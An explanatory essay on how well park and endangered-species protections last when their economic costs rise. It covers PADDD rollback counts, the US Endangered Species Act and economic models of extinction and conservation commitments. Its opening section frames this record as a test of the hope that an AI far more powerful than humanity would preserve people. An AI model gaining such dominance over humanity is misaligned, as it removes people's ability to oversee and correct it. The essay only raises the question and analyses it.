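# How well species and habitat protections last when their economic costs rise

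## What species and habitat protections promise, and what it means for them to last

Species and habitat protections are laws that limit what people may do to a kind of animal or plant, or to an area of land or sea, in order to preserve it. National parks are the most familiar form. Many countries forbid killing rare species, and some also restrict farming, building or logging where those species live.

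Species and habitat protections usually cost little on the day a government adopts them. Most of the cost comes later, as what economists call opportunity cost, the value of the best use that people give up to protect a species or place. A roadless forest with poor timber has an opportunity cost near zero. If prospectors then find copper under it, the cost may jump to hundreds of millions of dollars, even though the forest and the law have not changed. The government may then leave the copper in the ground, rewrite the rule, or keep the rule but not enforce it against miners. Durability here means whether a protection stays in force, and whether people obey it, when the cost of keeping it rises.

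People who think about advanced AI have begun to consult this record because some of them hope that an AI far more powerful than humanity would preserve humanity much as people preserve endangered species. Conservation is the closest thing to a test of that hope, since humans are the dominant agent in it, so powerful that the survival of other species depends on their choices.

### Protected areas and how governments undo them

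Conservation planners have tended to treat parks and reserves as permanent. Mascia and Pailler (2010), in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications*, reviewed published literature and news reports and found cases as far back as 1900 of governments legally weakening protected areas (downgrading), shrinking them (downsizing) and abolishing them (degazettement).

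Downgrading loosens the rules while the area stays protected. For example, a government downgrades a national park when it amends the park's law to permit mining. PADDDtracker, an online database of such changes, counts the downgrade once the amendment becomes law, even if no mining follows.

Downsizing moves the boundary inwards. If a government abolishes a park of 100 square kilometres and creates two parks of 45 square kilometres each inside the old limits, 10 square kilometres have lost their protection. (PADDDtracker uses this very example and puts the loss at 55, which looks like a slip.)

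Degazettement ends legal protection altogether. The word comes from the official gazettes in which governments publish their decrees. A state degazettes a reserve when, for example, it transfers the whole reserve to a private owner and withdraws government protection.

These definitions cover only changes in law. A rise in illegal quarrying inside a park is not a downgrade, and neither is a ministry's failure to enforce its own rules. An oil permit is not a downgrade if the law already allowed oil exploration there. A park that closes for lack of money or because of a war still counts as protected as long as its legal status stands. Mascia, Pailler and Krithivasan (2012) state in the *PADDDtracker.org Technical Guide* that their project collected no information on illegal activity or on how well protected areas were managed, and that it left out private reserves and community conservancies.

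Some entries in the database have causes other than economic gain. The listed causes include mining, oil and gas, forestry, industrial farming and infrastructure, but also land claims, where a government restores rights to indigenous or local people whom a park had displaced, and conservation planning, where officials redraw a group of parks to protect nature better. Mascia and Pailler found that the causes varied widely but centred on access to natural resources. That fits the idea that opportunity cost drives much of the weakening, though it does not establish that the cost rose before the protections were weakened.

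### How the US Endangered Species Act works

A species has no boundary for a legislature to redraw, so the law has to protect it by regulating what people do. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 does this in several steps, and officials may weigh cost at only some of them. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers the act for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service does so for marine species.

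Protection begins with listing. A species counts as endangered if it is in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant part of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to reach that state in the foreseeable future. Anyone may petition for a listing, and the agency then has 12 months to decide whether a well-supported petition is warranted. The U.S. Code's *Determination of endangered species and threatened species* gives five grounds for listing, including loss of habitat, overuse, and disease or predation. It requires the agency to decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial" here refers to trade data, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act* explains, and does not allow officials to consider a listing's economic effects, even if listing a fish would stop a dam.

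A tight budget can still delay a listing, even though the statute forbids officials to refuse one because of its cost. An agency may find a listing "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species qualifies but other pending cases come before it. The species then waits, monitored but without the protections that listing would trigger.

A species' protection also depends on whether it is listed as endangered or threatened. The Act's strongest prohibitions apply automatically only to endangered species; for threatened species, the agency writes rules. The Fish and Wildlife Service long had a "blanket rule" that gave threatened species most of the same protection by default. It dropped that default in 2019, restored it in 2024, and has now dropped it again for species it lists as threatened after August 20, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened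 Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). The Service must now write a rule for each of those species and consider economic effects as well as conservation when it does.

When the agency lists a species, it is also supposed to designate critical habitat, the areas essential to the species' conservation. At this step the statute does require it to consider economic impact. It may leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result. The Fish and Wildlife Service's 2026 rules turn part of this discretion into a duty. When someone brings credible evidence of a meaningful economic impact, the Service must weigh the benefits of each option and exclude the area if the balance favours exclusion, with the same exception for extinction. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) presents the revision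 as a matter of following the law. The new framework applies only to future designations.

Section 7 of the Act binds federal agencies. It reaches a long way into private business all the same, because it covers any private project that needs a federal permit or federal money. Before going ahead, the agency in charge must ensure that the action is not likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species or to destroy or adversely modify its critical habitat. The procedure, consultation, runs roughly as follows, in the account of the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026):

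1. The agency works out whether its action may affect a listed species. If harm is unlikely, the wildlife agency agrees in writing and the matter ends.
2. If harm is likely, formal consultation follows, and the wildlife agency issues a biological opinion.
3. If the opinion finds no jeopardy, it comes with an incidental take statement, which sets out how many animals the project will probably kill or harm and exempts that harm from the Act's prohibitions.
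4. If the opinion contains a jeopardy finding, the wildlife agency must identify any "reasonable and prudent alternatives", that is, other ways to carry out the project that would avoid jeopardy.
5. If no such alternative exists, the agency can give up the project, risk breaking the law, or apply to the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials with the power to exempt it.

The question at steps 2 to 4 is biological. Only the Committee, at the end, openly compares the project's benefits with those of other courses of action.

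Section 9 binds private citizens and companies as well. It prohibits the "take" of endangered animals, which the statute defines as harassing, harming, pursuing, hunting, shooting, wounding, killing, trapping, capturing or collecting them, or attempting to do so. How much the ban restricts land use depends on the meaning of "harm". The agencies had long read the word to include habitat destruction that actually kills or injures animals, but a rule that took effect in September 2026 deleted that definition, according to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”* (2026). Plants get less protection, since the ban on removing or damaging them covers federal land and elsewhere applies only where someone knowingly violates state law.

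Section 10 softens the ban by letting a landowner apply for a permit when an otherwise lawful project will incidentally kill or harm listed animals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2019) sets out the conditions. The applicant must submit a habitat conservation plan that describes the expected damage, the steps to reduce and offset it, and the rejected alternatives. The agency must then find that the plan has adequate funding and that the project will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery. These plans have become a large part of how the Act works in practice. The Environmental Law Institute counts more than 1,200 of them, covering more than 46 million acres. People who signed contracts before they had notice that a species might be listed, and who would suffer "undue economic hardship," can also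 get an exemption for up to a year.

Permits make it harder to judge whether a protection has lasted. A landowner who, with a permit, builds on part of a listed bird's habitat and pays to restore another part has obeyed the law, and the law remains in force, but some habitat has been lost because the land was valuable for another use. Whether the protection has weakened or lasted in such a case is partly a matter of definition.

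### Three ways to last

Researchers measure the fate of protections in different ways, and the measures can disagree about the same case.

The simplest test of whether a protection lasts is whether the law remains in force. Anyone can check this from statutes and decrees, and counts of protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD) record changes of this kind. But these counts leave out failures of enforcement, such as unpunished poaching and unstaffed ranger stations.

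Whether people obey the law and whether the government funds it are harder to measure. The Endangered Species Act's funding authorization expired in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *The Endangered Species Act*, Congress can still fund the Act and has done so, and its prohibitions apply whatever the budget. But recovery plans, five-year reviews and inspections all need staff, so a year of low funding can weaken this work without any change to the statute. The Act also lets private citizens sue violators and, in some cases, the agencies themselves, and these lawsuits have played a major part in enforcing it.

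The final measure is whether the species survives. Survival is the law's purpose, but it is an imperfect measure of how well the law works. Attwater's prairie chicken, a ground-nesting bird of the Texas and Louisiana coast, numbered about a million in the 1900s. Federal officials now put the population at about 200, and less than 1% of its prairie remains, according to KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026). The bird is listed as endangered, but its low numbers do not by themselves show that the listing failed, because a species has to become rare before it qualifies.

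The North Atlantic right whale shows that a protection can last in law while the species it covers still struggles. Hunters nearly wiped the whale out before a ban in the 1930s. That ban has held for some ninety years, but ship strikes and entanglement in fishing gear now kill the whales. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* reports 43 dead and 133 injured or in poor health since 2017, from a population now at about 380, of which only 70 are breeding females.

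Conversely, a government might abolish a remote reserve and the animals there might go on living as before, because nobody wanted the land.

The whale also shows why each protection should be considered separately. A ban on hunting costs the United States very little today because it no longer has a whaling industry. Ship speed limits do impose costs, and in March 2026 the federal ocean agency announced plans to rescind them.

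### Protections that nobody tested

The main risk in reading the evidence is mistaking protections that have always cost little for ones that have withstood rising costs. Governments often protect steep, dry or remote land that farmers and loggers have passed over, or restrict activities that have already died out. Such a protection may last for a century without preventing anyone from making a profit. It counts as having lasted, but it doesn't show what happens when costs rise.

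A little arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a country creates 100 parks and that 95 of them are intact fifty years later. Let q be the share of parks where the opportunity cost rose enough to tempt the government, and h the share of those that held anyway. If every untempted park survives, the overall survival rate S is

S = 1 − q(1 − h).

Three countries with 100 parks each could all have 95% of their parks still protected, with five parks losing protection in each country. If all 100 parks came under pressure in the first country, ten in the second and five in the third, the overall rate would be the same. But the share of parks under pressure that stayed protected would be 95% in the first, 50% in the second and zero in the third.

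The law can add to the problem because officials may drop expensive areas before they designate critical habitat, which leaves the designated areas cheaper than a set chosen on biology alone. A ten-year-old park has also had less time to become valuable than a hundred-year-old one. Species listing probably has the opposite bias. Habitat loss is the first of the Act's grounds for listing, and a species that qualifies on that ground usually does so because somebody wanted the land it lived on. Listed species are therefore more likely than parks to start out in conflict with an economic use, so a survival rate for one kind of protection cannot simply be applied to the other.

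Showing that a protection lasts under pressure requires evidence that it was tested. One sign is a jeopardy finding with no workable alternative, because the law then blocks a project that a federal agency wants. Another is a proposal to weaken the protection. PADDDtracker records proposals to weaken protected areas once a government has formally taken them up, and notes when legislators vote them down or officials withdraw them. A defeated plan for a mine is therefore recorded as a case where a protection came under pressure and held.

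Even this can miss protections that deter proposals. Mining companies may never submit a proposal for a park with very strong legal and public backing, because they can see that they would lose. In a database of proposals, that park looks the same as one with nothing worth mining. Telling them apart requires measuring the cost of protection separately, from the price of the ore or the value of the land, and then checking what happened to the protection.

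## What economic theory predicts when protection becomes more costly

Economists began studying extinction with animals that people hunt or fish for profit. For a long time the usual explanation was open access, where nobody owns the herd and each hunter takes what he can before the others do. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed that in some conditions even an owner, who could harvest a living herd every year, makes the most profit by killing every animal and investing the money.

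### A herd as an investment

Clark's result depends on how fast the herd grows, how much the owner prefers money now to money later, and what it costs to catch an animal.

The growth function G(x) is the number of animals that a herd of size x adds in a year, after natural deaths. A common form is G(x) = g·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the largest herd the habitat can support and g is the highest growth rate, which the herd approaches when it is small. The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future income, which for a business is roughly the return its money could earn elsewhere. The harvest cost c(x) is the cost of catching one animal, and it rises as animals become scarce. The price of an animal is p.

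An owner who spares one more animal gives up a profit of p − c(x) today. In return the herd grows by a different amount, and hunting gets slightly cheaper because animals are easier to find. The owner should keep sparing animals until the return on doing so falls to the return on other investments:

G′(x) + [−c′(x)·G(x)] / [p − c(x)] = r.

The first term is the growth that one more animal adds, and the second is the saving in hunting costs. If the left side is below r at every herd size, no herd is worth keeping. This happens only if the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch and the discount rate is high compared with the growth rate. In the standard version, the owner keeps a herd if r is below g and kills it off if r is above 2g. Between g and 2g, the choice depends on how steeply hunting costs rise as the herd shrinks.

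Suppose a slow-growing animal, such as a large whale, has a K of 100,000 and a g of 4% a year, and each animal brings a profit of $10,000 however many remain. If other investments pay 6%, killing the whole herd raises $1 billion, which then earns $60 million a year forever. The owner could instead keep 50,000 animals, the size at which the herd adds the most animals each year. Selling the other 50,000 raises $500 million, which earns $30 million a year, and harvesting 1,000 animals a year adds $10 million. The total of $40 million a year is less than $60 million, so a profit-maximizing owner kills the whole herd.

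At a discount rate of 2%, the same owner keeps a herd. Killing all the whales now and investing the proceeds yields only $20 million a year. Keeping 25,000 whales yields $22.5 million a year, with $15 million from the invested proceeds and $7.5 million from the harvest. Only the return on other investments differs between the two cases.

The example assumes that the owner could sell 100,000 whales without the price collapsing. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) instead lets the benefit per animal change with the size of the harvest. In that model, extinction could still be optimal when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the herd was small to begin with. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) adds that if a species needs some minimum number of animals to survive, a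 small enough starting herd makes extinction optimal at any discount rate.

This result is unfavorable to endangered species, whose populations are small by definition. In the same models, though, they get some protection from the fact that the last animals are usually expensive to find. In *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck 1979), extinction depends only on how the smallest population that can survive compares with the smallest population that anyone can profitably exploit. If hunters give up while enough animals remain to breed, the species survives. A higher price makes this less likely, because hunting then stays profitable at smaller populations.

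### When the land is worth more than the animal

Most threatened species are not hunted. Most beetles and freshwater mussels have no market, so Clark's owner has no reason to kill them, yet such species still disappear. Timothy Swanson (1994) explained this in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* by treating everything a country owns, including its wild species, as a set of assets. As a country develops, it replaces assets that yield little, including species with low value or slow growth, with assets that yield more. Overhunting and biodiversity loss both result from this choice.

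On land, the choice that matters most is usually what to do with the ground a species lives on. An owner who leaves a hectare wild gives up, each year, the return on its market price. If L is the price of the hectare and v is the yearly income that wildlife brings to the owner, through tourism or hunting fees for example, then a profit-seeking owner keeps the habitat only if

v ≥ r·L.

At a rate of 5%, land worth $2,000 a hectare has to earn $100 a hectare each year. If a new road raises the price to $6,000, it has to earn $300, even though the wildlife hasn't changed. For most species v is zero, so almost any crop earns more.

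Fast breeding saves a species in Clark's model, but it does little for a frog whose pond has been paved over. The two accounts can also lead to different conclusions about policy. A ban on the ivory trade lowers the price of tusks, which makes elephants safer in Clark's model. In Swanson's account, the ban may also give farmers another reason to replace elephants with cattle, because it removes a source of income from keeping elephants on the land. Which effect is larger depends on whether poachers or farmers are the bigger threat, and on whether farmers received any of the ivory income.

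Part of the problem is that v leaves out most of the reasons people care about wildlife. Someone in Oslo may be glad that a rainforest frog exists, but the landowner in the Amazon cannot charge her for it. A law against clearing the forest can make up for this, but it does not change r·L, only who bears the cost. As the land becomes more valuable, its owners gain more by lobbying against the law or ignoring it. The theory therefore predicts that protections will weaken where land values rise, and researchers can check this against the record of park protections that governments have rolled back.

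### Reasons to wait

The best-known economic argument on the other side concerns irreversible loss. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers the development of a natural area before anyone knows what it is worth. If development is permanent and people will learn more with time, waiting has a value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses.

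Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. The dam is worth $100 million if the company builds it now and $95 million if it builds it next year. Biologists will report on the valley's wildlife within the year, and the undammed valley is equally likely to prove worth $180 million or nothing. Its average value is $90 million, so a planner who compares averages approves the dam today. A planner who waits for the report can keep the valley if it is worth $180 million and dam it if it is worth nothing, for an average of $137.5 million (half of $180 million plus half of $95 million).

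The chance to learn more by waiting also raises the dam value at which protection fails. It increases the threshold from $90 million to about $171 million, if a year's delay still costs 5% of the dam's value. This effect lasts only while there is something left to find out, so if the biologists report that the valley is ordinary, the planner floods it.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for a wildlife survey but less so for an oil field, where companies learn how much oil there is by drilling, so a little development could provide the information. Protection can also impose permanent costs. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment may be impossible to recover, and fishing fleets are the usual example. If a government closes a fishery for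 ten years, the boats rust and the crews leave, and it may not be able to restore the industry to its former state.

### A standard with an exit

Another approach starts from caution and considers costs only at the end. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, trace it to the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup, who proposed that society keep enough of each living resource to avoid irreversible depletion. Richard Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978) gave this safe minimum standard the form economists usually discuss, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large".

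The standard reverses the burden of proof. A normal cost-benefit comparison favors a dam with modest profits over a species with no known use. Under the standard, the species is protected unless someone shows that saving it would be very expensive.

Bishop at first supported the rule with game theory. He treated the decision as a game against nature, in which a cautious player picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Thirteen years later he withdrew that support. *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, which he wrote with Ready, showed that two equally plausible games lead to opposite choices. Suppose that saving a plant costs $10 million, and that a disease would do $100 million of damage unless the plant supplies a cure. If the plant is known to hold the cure but the disease may never come, the player loses at most $10 million by saving the plant and at most $100 million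 by letting it go, so the cautious player saves it. If the disease is certain but the plant may not hold a cure, the player could lose $110 million by saving the plant, because the player may pay for it and suffer the disease anyway. Letting it go would lose at most $100 million, so the cautious player lets it go.

That leaves the safe minimum standard resting on a moral judgment, which may always have been its proper basis. The standard also has an "unless" clause that allows protection to be abandoned when it becomes expensive, which is when anyone would want to rely on the rule.

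Bishop called the level at which a cost becomes unacceptable a matter of distribution between generations. The people who would pay for protection vote, own land and hire lawyers, while most of the people who would miss the species have not been born. US law gives the decision to the Endangered Species Committee, and other countries leave it to ministers or legislatures, all of whom answer to people alive today.

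Even a firm threshold may only delay the loss of protection. Suppose a country promises to protect a species as long as the yearly cost stays below 1% of national income, and the cost today is a hundredth of that limit. If the cost grows at 5% a year and income at 2%, the cost reaches the limit after about 160 years. It would reach a limit fixed in dollars sooner. It would never reach a limit that rose as fast as the cost, but such a limit would be equivalent to having none.

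### Promises that other people inherit

The analysis so far has assumed a single planner who makes each decision and keeps to it. In practice, protections pass from one government to the next, and a promise lasts only if later decision-makers want to keep it or cannot break it. A parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. Constitutions and treaties make repeal harder, but rarely impossible.

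*The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2022) models a series of governments, each of which inherits a forest, clears part of it, and leaves the rest to its successor. A party gains more from clearing forest while it is in power, because it controls the money then, and it may not be in power next time.

A government that expects its successors to clear the forest has less reason to protect it, because the trees will be lost anyway and someone else will get the proceeds. Expected future clearing therefore increases clearing now, which makes the remaining forest less worth saving, and so on. In a rough calibration to Brazil, Harstad found that this feedback added about 2.2 times the direct effect of any change. If higher beef prices directly raised clearing by one percentage point, the total rise would be about 3.2 points. In the same calibration, clearing falls from 2% of the forest every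 four years to 0.5% if the ruling party is certain to stay in office. Harstad calls the exercise "a very first attempt", and the numbers depend on guesses about things like how much money ruling parties keep for themselves.

The feedback also helps people who want the forest cleared more than it helps people who want to save it. A farm lobby has to pay a government only once for each hectare, because a cleared forest stays cleared. A foreign donor has to pay every year, and today's ministers care little about payments that will go to their rivals. Using Harstad's numbers for Brazil, an extra dollar of value to the lobby changes the clearing rate 3.7 times as much as an extra dollar of value to the donor.

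Suppose a standing forest is worth twice as much to the donor as the cleared land is to the lobby, and both values then double. The best policy for everyone together is to clear less than before, but in Harstad's model the government clears more. Higher stakes can therefore weaken protection even when the value of keeping the forest rises as fast as the value of clearing it. Harstad says that researchers still have to test his prediction that lobbies for exploitation outweigh donors. Other parts of the model have some support, such as research that links competitive elections to faster deforestation.

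Julia Kane (2023), in *The conservation multiplier*, describes one of Harstad's proposals for constraining future governments, a loan that a country has to repay only if it exploits the resource. A later government that cleared the forest would then have to repay the loan. The present government would also have more reason to conserve, since it would expect the forest to survive. Norway had no such contract with Brazil. When deforestation surged after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, Norway could do little beyond suspending its payments to the Amazon Fund, which pays to prevent deforestation. But a debt contract works only if somebody outside the country can enforce repayment.

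Voters may also restrain extraction. In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted to halt oil production in part of Yasuní National Park, although their president wanted more drilling. Harstad told Kane that this fits the model, in which governments extract faster than voters want.

Selling the forest to a buyer who wants to keep it often fails too, and *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) explains why. The buyer has no reason to pay while the present owner leaves the forest alone. If the buyer never pays, the owner will cut. But if the owner is sure to cut, the buyer will hurry to pay, and then the owner should wait for the money. In the model, the buyer therefore buys and the owner cuts with some probability each period.

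Suppose cutting a forest is worth $1 million to its owner and keeping it is worth $4 million to a buyer. Suppose also that the two would agree on a price of $2 million and that both discount the future by 5% a year. By Harstad's formulas, the buyer buys with a probability of about 5.3% each year, and if there is no sale, the owner cuts with a probability of about 4.8%. The buyer eventually saves the forest only 54% of the time, although it is worth four times as much standing as cut.

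If the opportunity cost rises so that cutting is worth $1.5 million, and the price rises as bargaining would suggest, the yearly chance of cutting goes up to about 6.5%. But the buyer also takes the threat more seriously, so the yearly chance of a purchase nearly doubles, to 9.5%. The forest's chance of ending up protected rises from 54% to 62%. By contrast, doubling the forest's value to the buyer lowers that chance to about 40%, because the owner asks for more and the buyer puts off paying. These results depend on the buyer being free not to negotiate, and on each side keeping the same strategy from year to year.

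An owner in this position has good reason to build logging roads but no good reason to make the standing forest more valuable. People sometimes carry out such threats. Harstad cites villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed with the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, to protect bottlenose dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

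### The arithmetic of repeated tests

A protection meant to last for ever has to survive every government and every rise in prices. Let h stand, from here on, for the chance in any one year of a fatal lapse, meaning a failure of protection that ends in the loss of the species. If h is the same every year, and each year's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that the species survives T years is

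(1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance of a fatal lapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of losing a species is small over a political career, but over a thousand years the species is more likely to disappear than to survive. For it to have a 90% chance of surviving that long, people would have to keep the yearly risk to about one in 9,500.

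The annual risk h can fall over time. Industries that wanted the resource may die out, as commercial whaling did in the United States. A park may attract hotel owners and guides who will defend it. A species that recovers from 300 animals to 30,000 can survive a lapse in protection that would have wiped it out at 300. If h starts at 0.1% and halves every fifty years, the risks of all future years add up to about 7%, and the species has a 93% chance of lasting indefinitely.

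The average rate of loss can also fall without any species becoming safer. If half of a group of protected species have a 1% yearly risk of loss and the other half have a 0.01% risk, the average risk starts at about 0.5%. After a century it is less than 0.3%, because most of the higher-risk species have gone.

The risk of losing protection can also rise, with the value of land on Swanson's account, and in Harstad's model when governments expect their successors to give in. The risks in different years are also linked, because a long boom in beef prices puts pressure on every forest in a region at once, for years.

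A parliament that repeals a protection can restore it five years later, and little may be lost if the animals are still there, but extinction is permanent. The yearly risk, h, is therefore the chance of a lapse multiplied by the chance that the species dies out before the protection is restored. If protections lapse once in twenty years on average, and one lapse in fifty leads to extinction, h is 0.1%. A government can lower h by making lapses rarer, or by keeping populations large enough, and in enough different places, to survive them.

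## Counts of protected areas weakened, shrunk or abolished, and what predicts it

Lapses in protection are easier to count for parks than for species, because a government that weakens a park usually has to change a law or decree. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) collected these changes from around the world and found 3,749 in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018.

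### The global count

The researchers searched legal archives and consulted experts in the United States and the nine Amazonian countries. For 66 other countries, they used existing records, some from systematic searches and others from chance finds or reports by the public. PADDDtracker publishes the records that have passed peer review.

Each change to each protected area counts as one event, so a law that loosens the rules in forty parks adds forty events. Broad changes like this account for 89% of all events.

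| | Events | Protection removed (km²) | Rules loosened (km²) | Share tied to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1892–2017 | 269 | 15,555 | 511,307 | 13% |
| Amazonian countries, 1961–2017 | 440 | 154,857 | 209,004 | 83% |
| World, 1892–2018 | 3,749 | 519,857 | 1,659,972 | 62% of events with a known cause |

The land that lost all protection covers slightly more than Spain. Adding the areas where protection was loosened brings the total to about 2.18 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Greenland. Golden Kroner and colleagues put the total area affected at 1.96 million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico, so some land evidently appears in more than one event.

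About three-quarters of this land kept its protected status under weaker rules, but later summaries sometimes treat all of it as lost. For example, the University of Kent wrote in *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* that the decisions had "stripped protections from an area roughly the size of Greenland".

The US share tied to industry is low because one 2016 regulation accounts for 186 of the 269 US events. In it, the National Park Service provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in parks for traditional purposes, if this had no significant ecological impact. In 2017 President Trump cut 4,657 square kilometres from Bears Ears National Monument and 3,488 from Grand Staircase–Escalante, which together make up just over half of the US land area removed from protection over 125 years. President Biden restored both monuments in 2021.

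About 78% of the events with a known date happened in 2000 or later, and 64% in 2008 or later. (The paper swaps the event counts behind these percentages.) Governments had far more parks to weaken by 2000, and recent laws are probably easier to find, so these figures don't show that parks have become less secure. PADDDtracker has since raised its count to more than 4,400 events by 2020, and the shares related to industry (61%) and dated 2000 or later (77%) are nearly the same as before.

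### What "two-thirds" refers to

Golden Kroner and colleagues linked 1,884 events to industrial-scale extraction and development, which includes infrastructure, mining, oil and gas, logging, fishing and large farms. They put the share at 62%, counting only the 3,015 events with a known cause. The share of all 3,749 events is 50%, and it would be 70% if every event with no known cause were industrial.

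Later summaries often give the figure as two-thirds. Kate Grimwood's *Imperial study highlights overlooked crisis of conservation abandonment* does so for what are clearly the same events, so it looks like 62% rounded up. Her examples of the industries involved, mining and logging, are a little misleading, because infrastructure such as roads and dams caused about 1,340 of the events, compared with 170 for mining and 86 for forestry.

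The main causes of rollbacks differ depending on whether one counts events or land area. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of Myanmar that also reanalyses the global database, covers 2,186 events from 1989 to 2020 that governments had not reversed. Infrastructure caused more than half of these events but accounted for only 17% of the affected area. Subsistence use accounted for 21% of the area, and 40% of the area had more than one cause. One event covered 740,000 square kilometres, about 30% of the total.

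### How much of the world's protected land this is

The area removed from protection is about 1.1% of the total area protected when Golden Kroner and colleagues wrote. If nearly all of it was on land, where researchers have done most of their searching, it is about 2.6% of protected land. Governments had by then protected nearly 15% of the world's land and 7.3% of its oceans. That is roughly 20 million square kilometres on land and 26 million at sea, based on about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica and 360 million of ocean.

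The yearly rate of loss is better estimated from 2000 onward than over the full 127 years, because most protected areas are recent and the longer period would give a misleadingly low rate. If the area removed each year was proportional to the number of events, about 405,000 square kilometres lost protection from 2000 to 2018, or 21,000 a year. Protected land probably averaged around 17 million square kilometres over those years, so the loss rate was about 0.13% a year, or one hectare in 800.

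If that rate continued, 88% of today's protected land would still be legally protected after a century, and 29% after a thousand years. These figures can't be used directly in the earlier calculation of how long a species survives, because animals may remain on land that loses protection or disappear from land that keeps it.

Governments later reversed 24% of the events worldwide and 67% of those in the Amazonian countries, so the net loss is smaller than the gross estimate. But the estimate also leaves out some losses, and this undercounting may be the larger error.

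### What the count misses

Protected Planet (2025), the international database of protected areas, listed 303,770 areas in October 2025. The number known to have been weakened, shrunk or abolished at least once is 3,048, equal to about 1% of that total. The share is far higher in several countries whose archives researchers have searched properly.

| Country | Protected areas with at least one event | Notes |
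|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 85% | National laws opened many parks at once |
| Peru | 43% | National laws opened many parks at once |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 43% | |
| Myanmar | 43% (20 of 46) | Boundary reductions only |
| Australia | 20% | Land parks only |
| Bolivia | 5% | Some parks allowed extraction from the start |
| Brazil | 4% | Many of the recent events were for dams |
| Guyana and Suriname | None | |

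The most thorough searches may have focused on countries where researchers already suspected a problem, so these shares probably overstate the world average. They still suggest that 1% is much too low.

The global database missed nearly all of the events in Myanmar. It held one, which was too incomplete to use, while *Protected Areas Under Threat* found 73 in the national archives, the government gazette and forest department reports. The government removed protection from 1,231 square kilometres between 1989 and 2020, about 3% of the country's protected land. That is roughly 0.1% a year, close to the global estimate above, though one country is a weak check on that estimate.

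National law also affects the count. The rules that created certain Bolivian parks allow oil drilling, so new oil permits there are not downgrades. A country can therefore have no recorded downgrades because its parks were weakly protected from the start.

The database also gives equal weight to very different changes. One of the Myanmar events removed 0.0015 square kilometres, about the size of six tennis courts. Another removed 576 square kilometres from Pidaung Wildlife Sanctuary, which has lost 83% of its area since 1989. Correcting a boundary around a village and opening a park to a copper mine each count as one event. Governments made about 1.7% of the changes for conservation planning, and 28% of those with known causes involved local land pressures or claims. Judging whether protections give way to rising costs therefore depends on the purpose and area of each change and whether it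 lasted.

The recorded reason for removing protection can be unreliable. Myanmar's government cited degradation when it removed protection from most of Pidaung sanctuary, and degradation is the recorded reason for 47% of the area that the country's parks lost. But satellite data show that forest still covered most of the sanctuary in 2000, several years before the largest removal.

Golden Kroner and colleagues also found at least 737 proposals for such changes in the United States. About 90% were made since 2000, and nearly all of those were for industrial development. Only 34 of the changes the US government enacted were for industrial purposes. A few bills inflate the count of proposals, including a border-security measure from 2011 and 2015 that would have affected 191 protected areas. Still, most proposals to weaken US protected areas for industry have failed.

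Supporters of oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge made 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years before Congress approved drilling in 2017. A protection can survive 99% of the attempts to weaken it and still be lost within a few decades if its opponents can keep trying.

International recognition does not guarantee protection. Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat*, found 23 enacted or proposed rollbacks inside natural World Heritage Sites. Oman cut its oryx sanctuary so severely that the site lost its World Heritage listing. The Congolese government granted an oil concession in Virunga National Park, another World Heritage Site, in 2006. Exploration there stopped in 2014, but a 2015 law allows oil exploration in every protected area in the country.

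### Parks on land that few people wanted

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) compared protected land with the rest of the land in 147 countries. In most countries, parks were at higher elevations, on steeper slopes and farther from roads and cities, which is evidence that governments tend to put parks where they cost little. Much of the protected land would have kept its forest without a park.

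This siting bias makes parks look better at stopping deforestation than they are. Suppose parks lost 2% of their forest in ten years while unprotected land lost 12%. The parks seem to have saved 10% of their forest. But if unprotected land with the same slope and the same distance from a road lost only 5%, the parks saved 3%. Researchers call this kind of comparison matching, because they pair each piece of protected land with similar land outside.

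In a 2011 study, Joppa and Pfaff used matching on the same 147 countries. Protection reduced the clearing of natural land in about 75% of them, but matching cut the estimated benefit by half or more in about 80% of countries.

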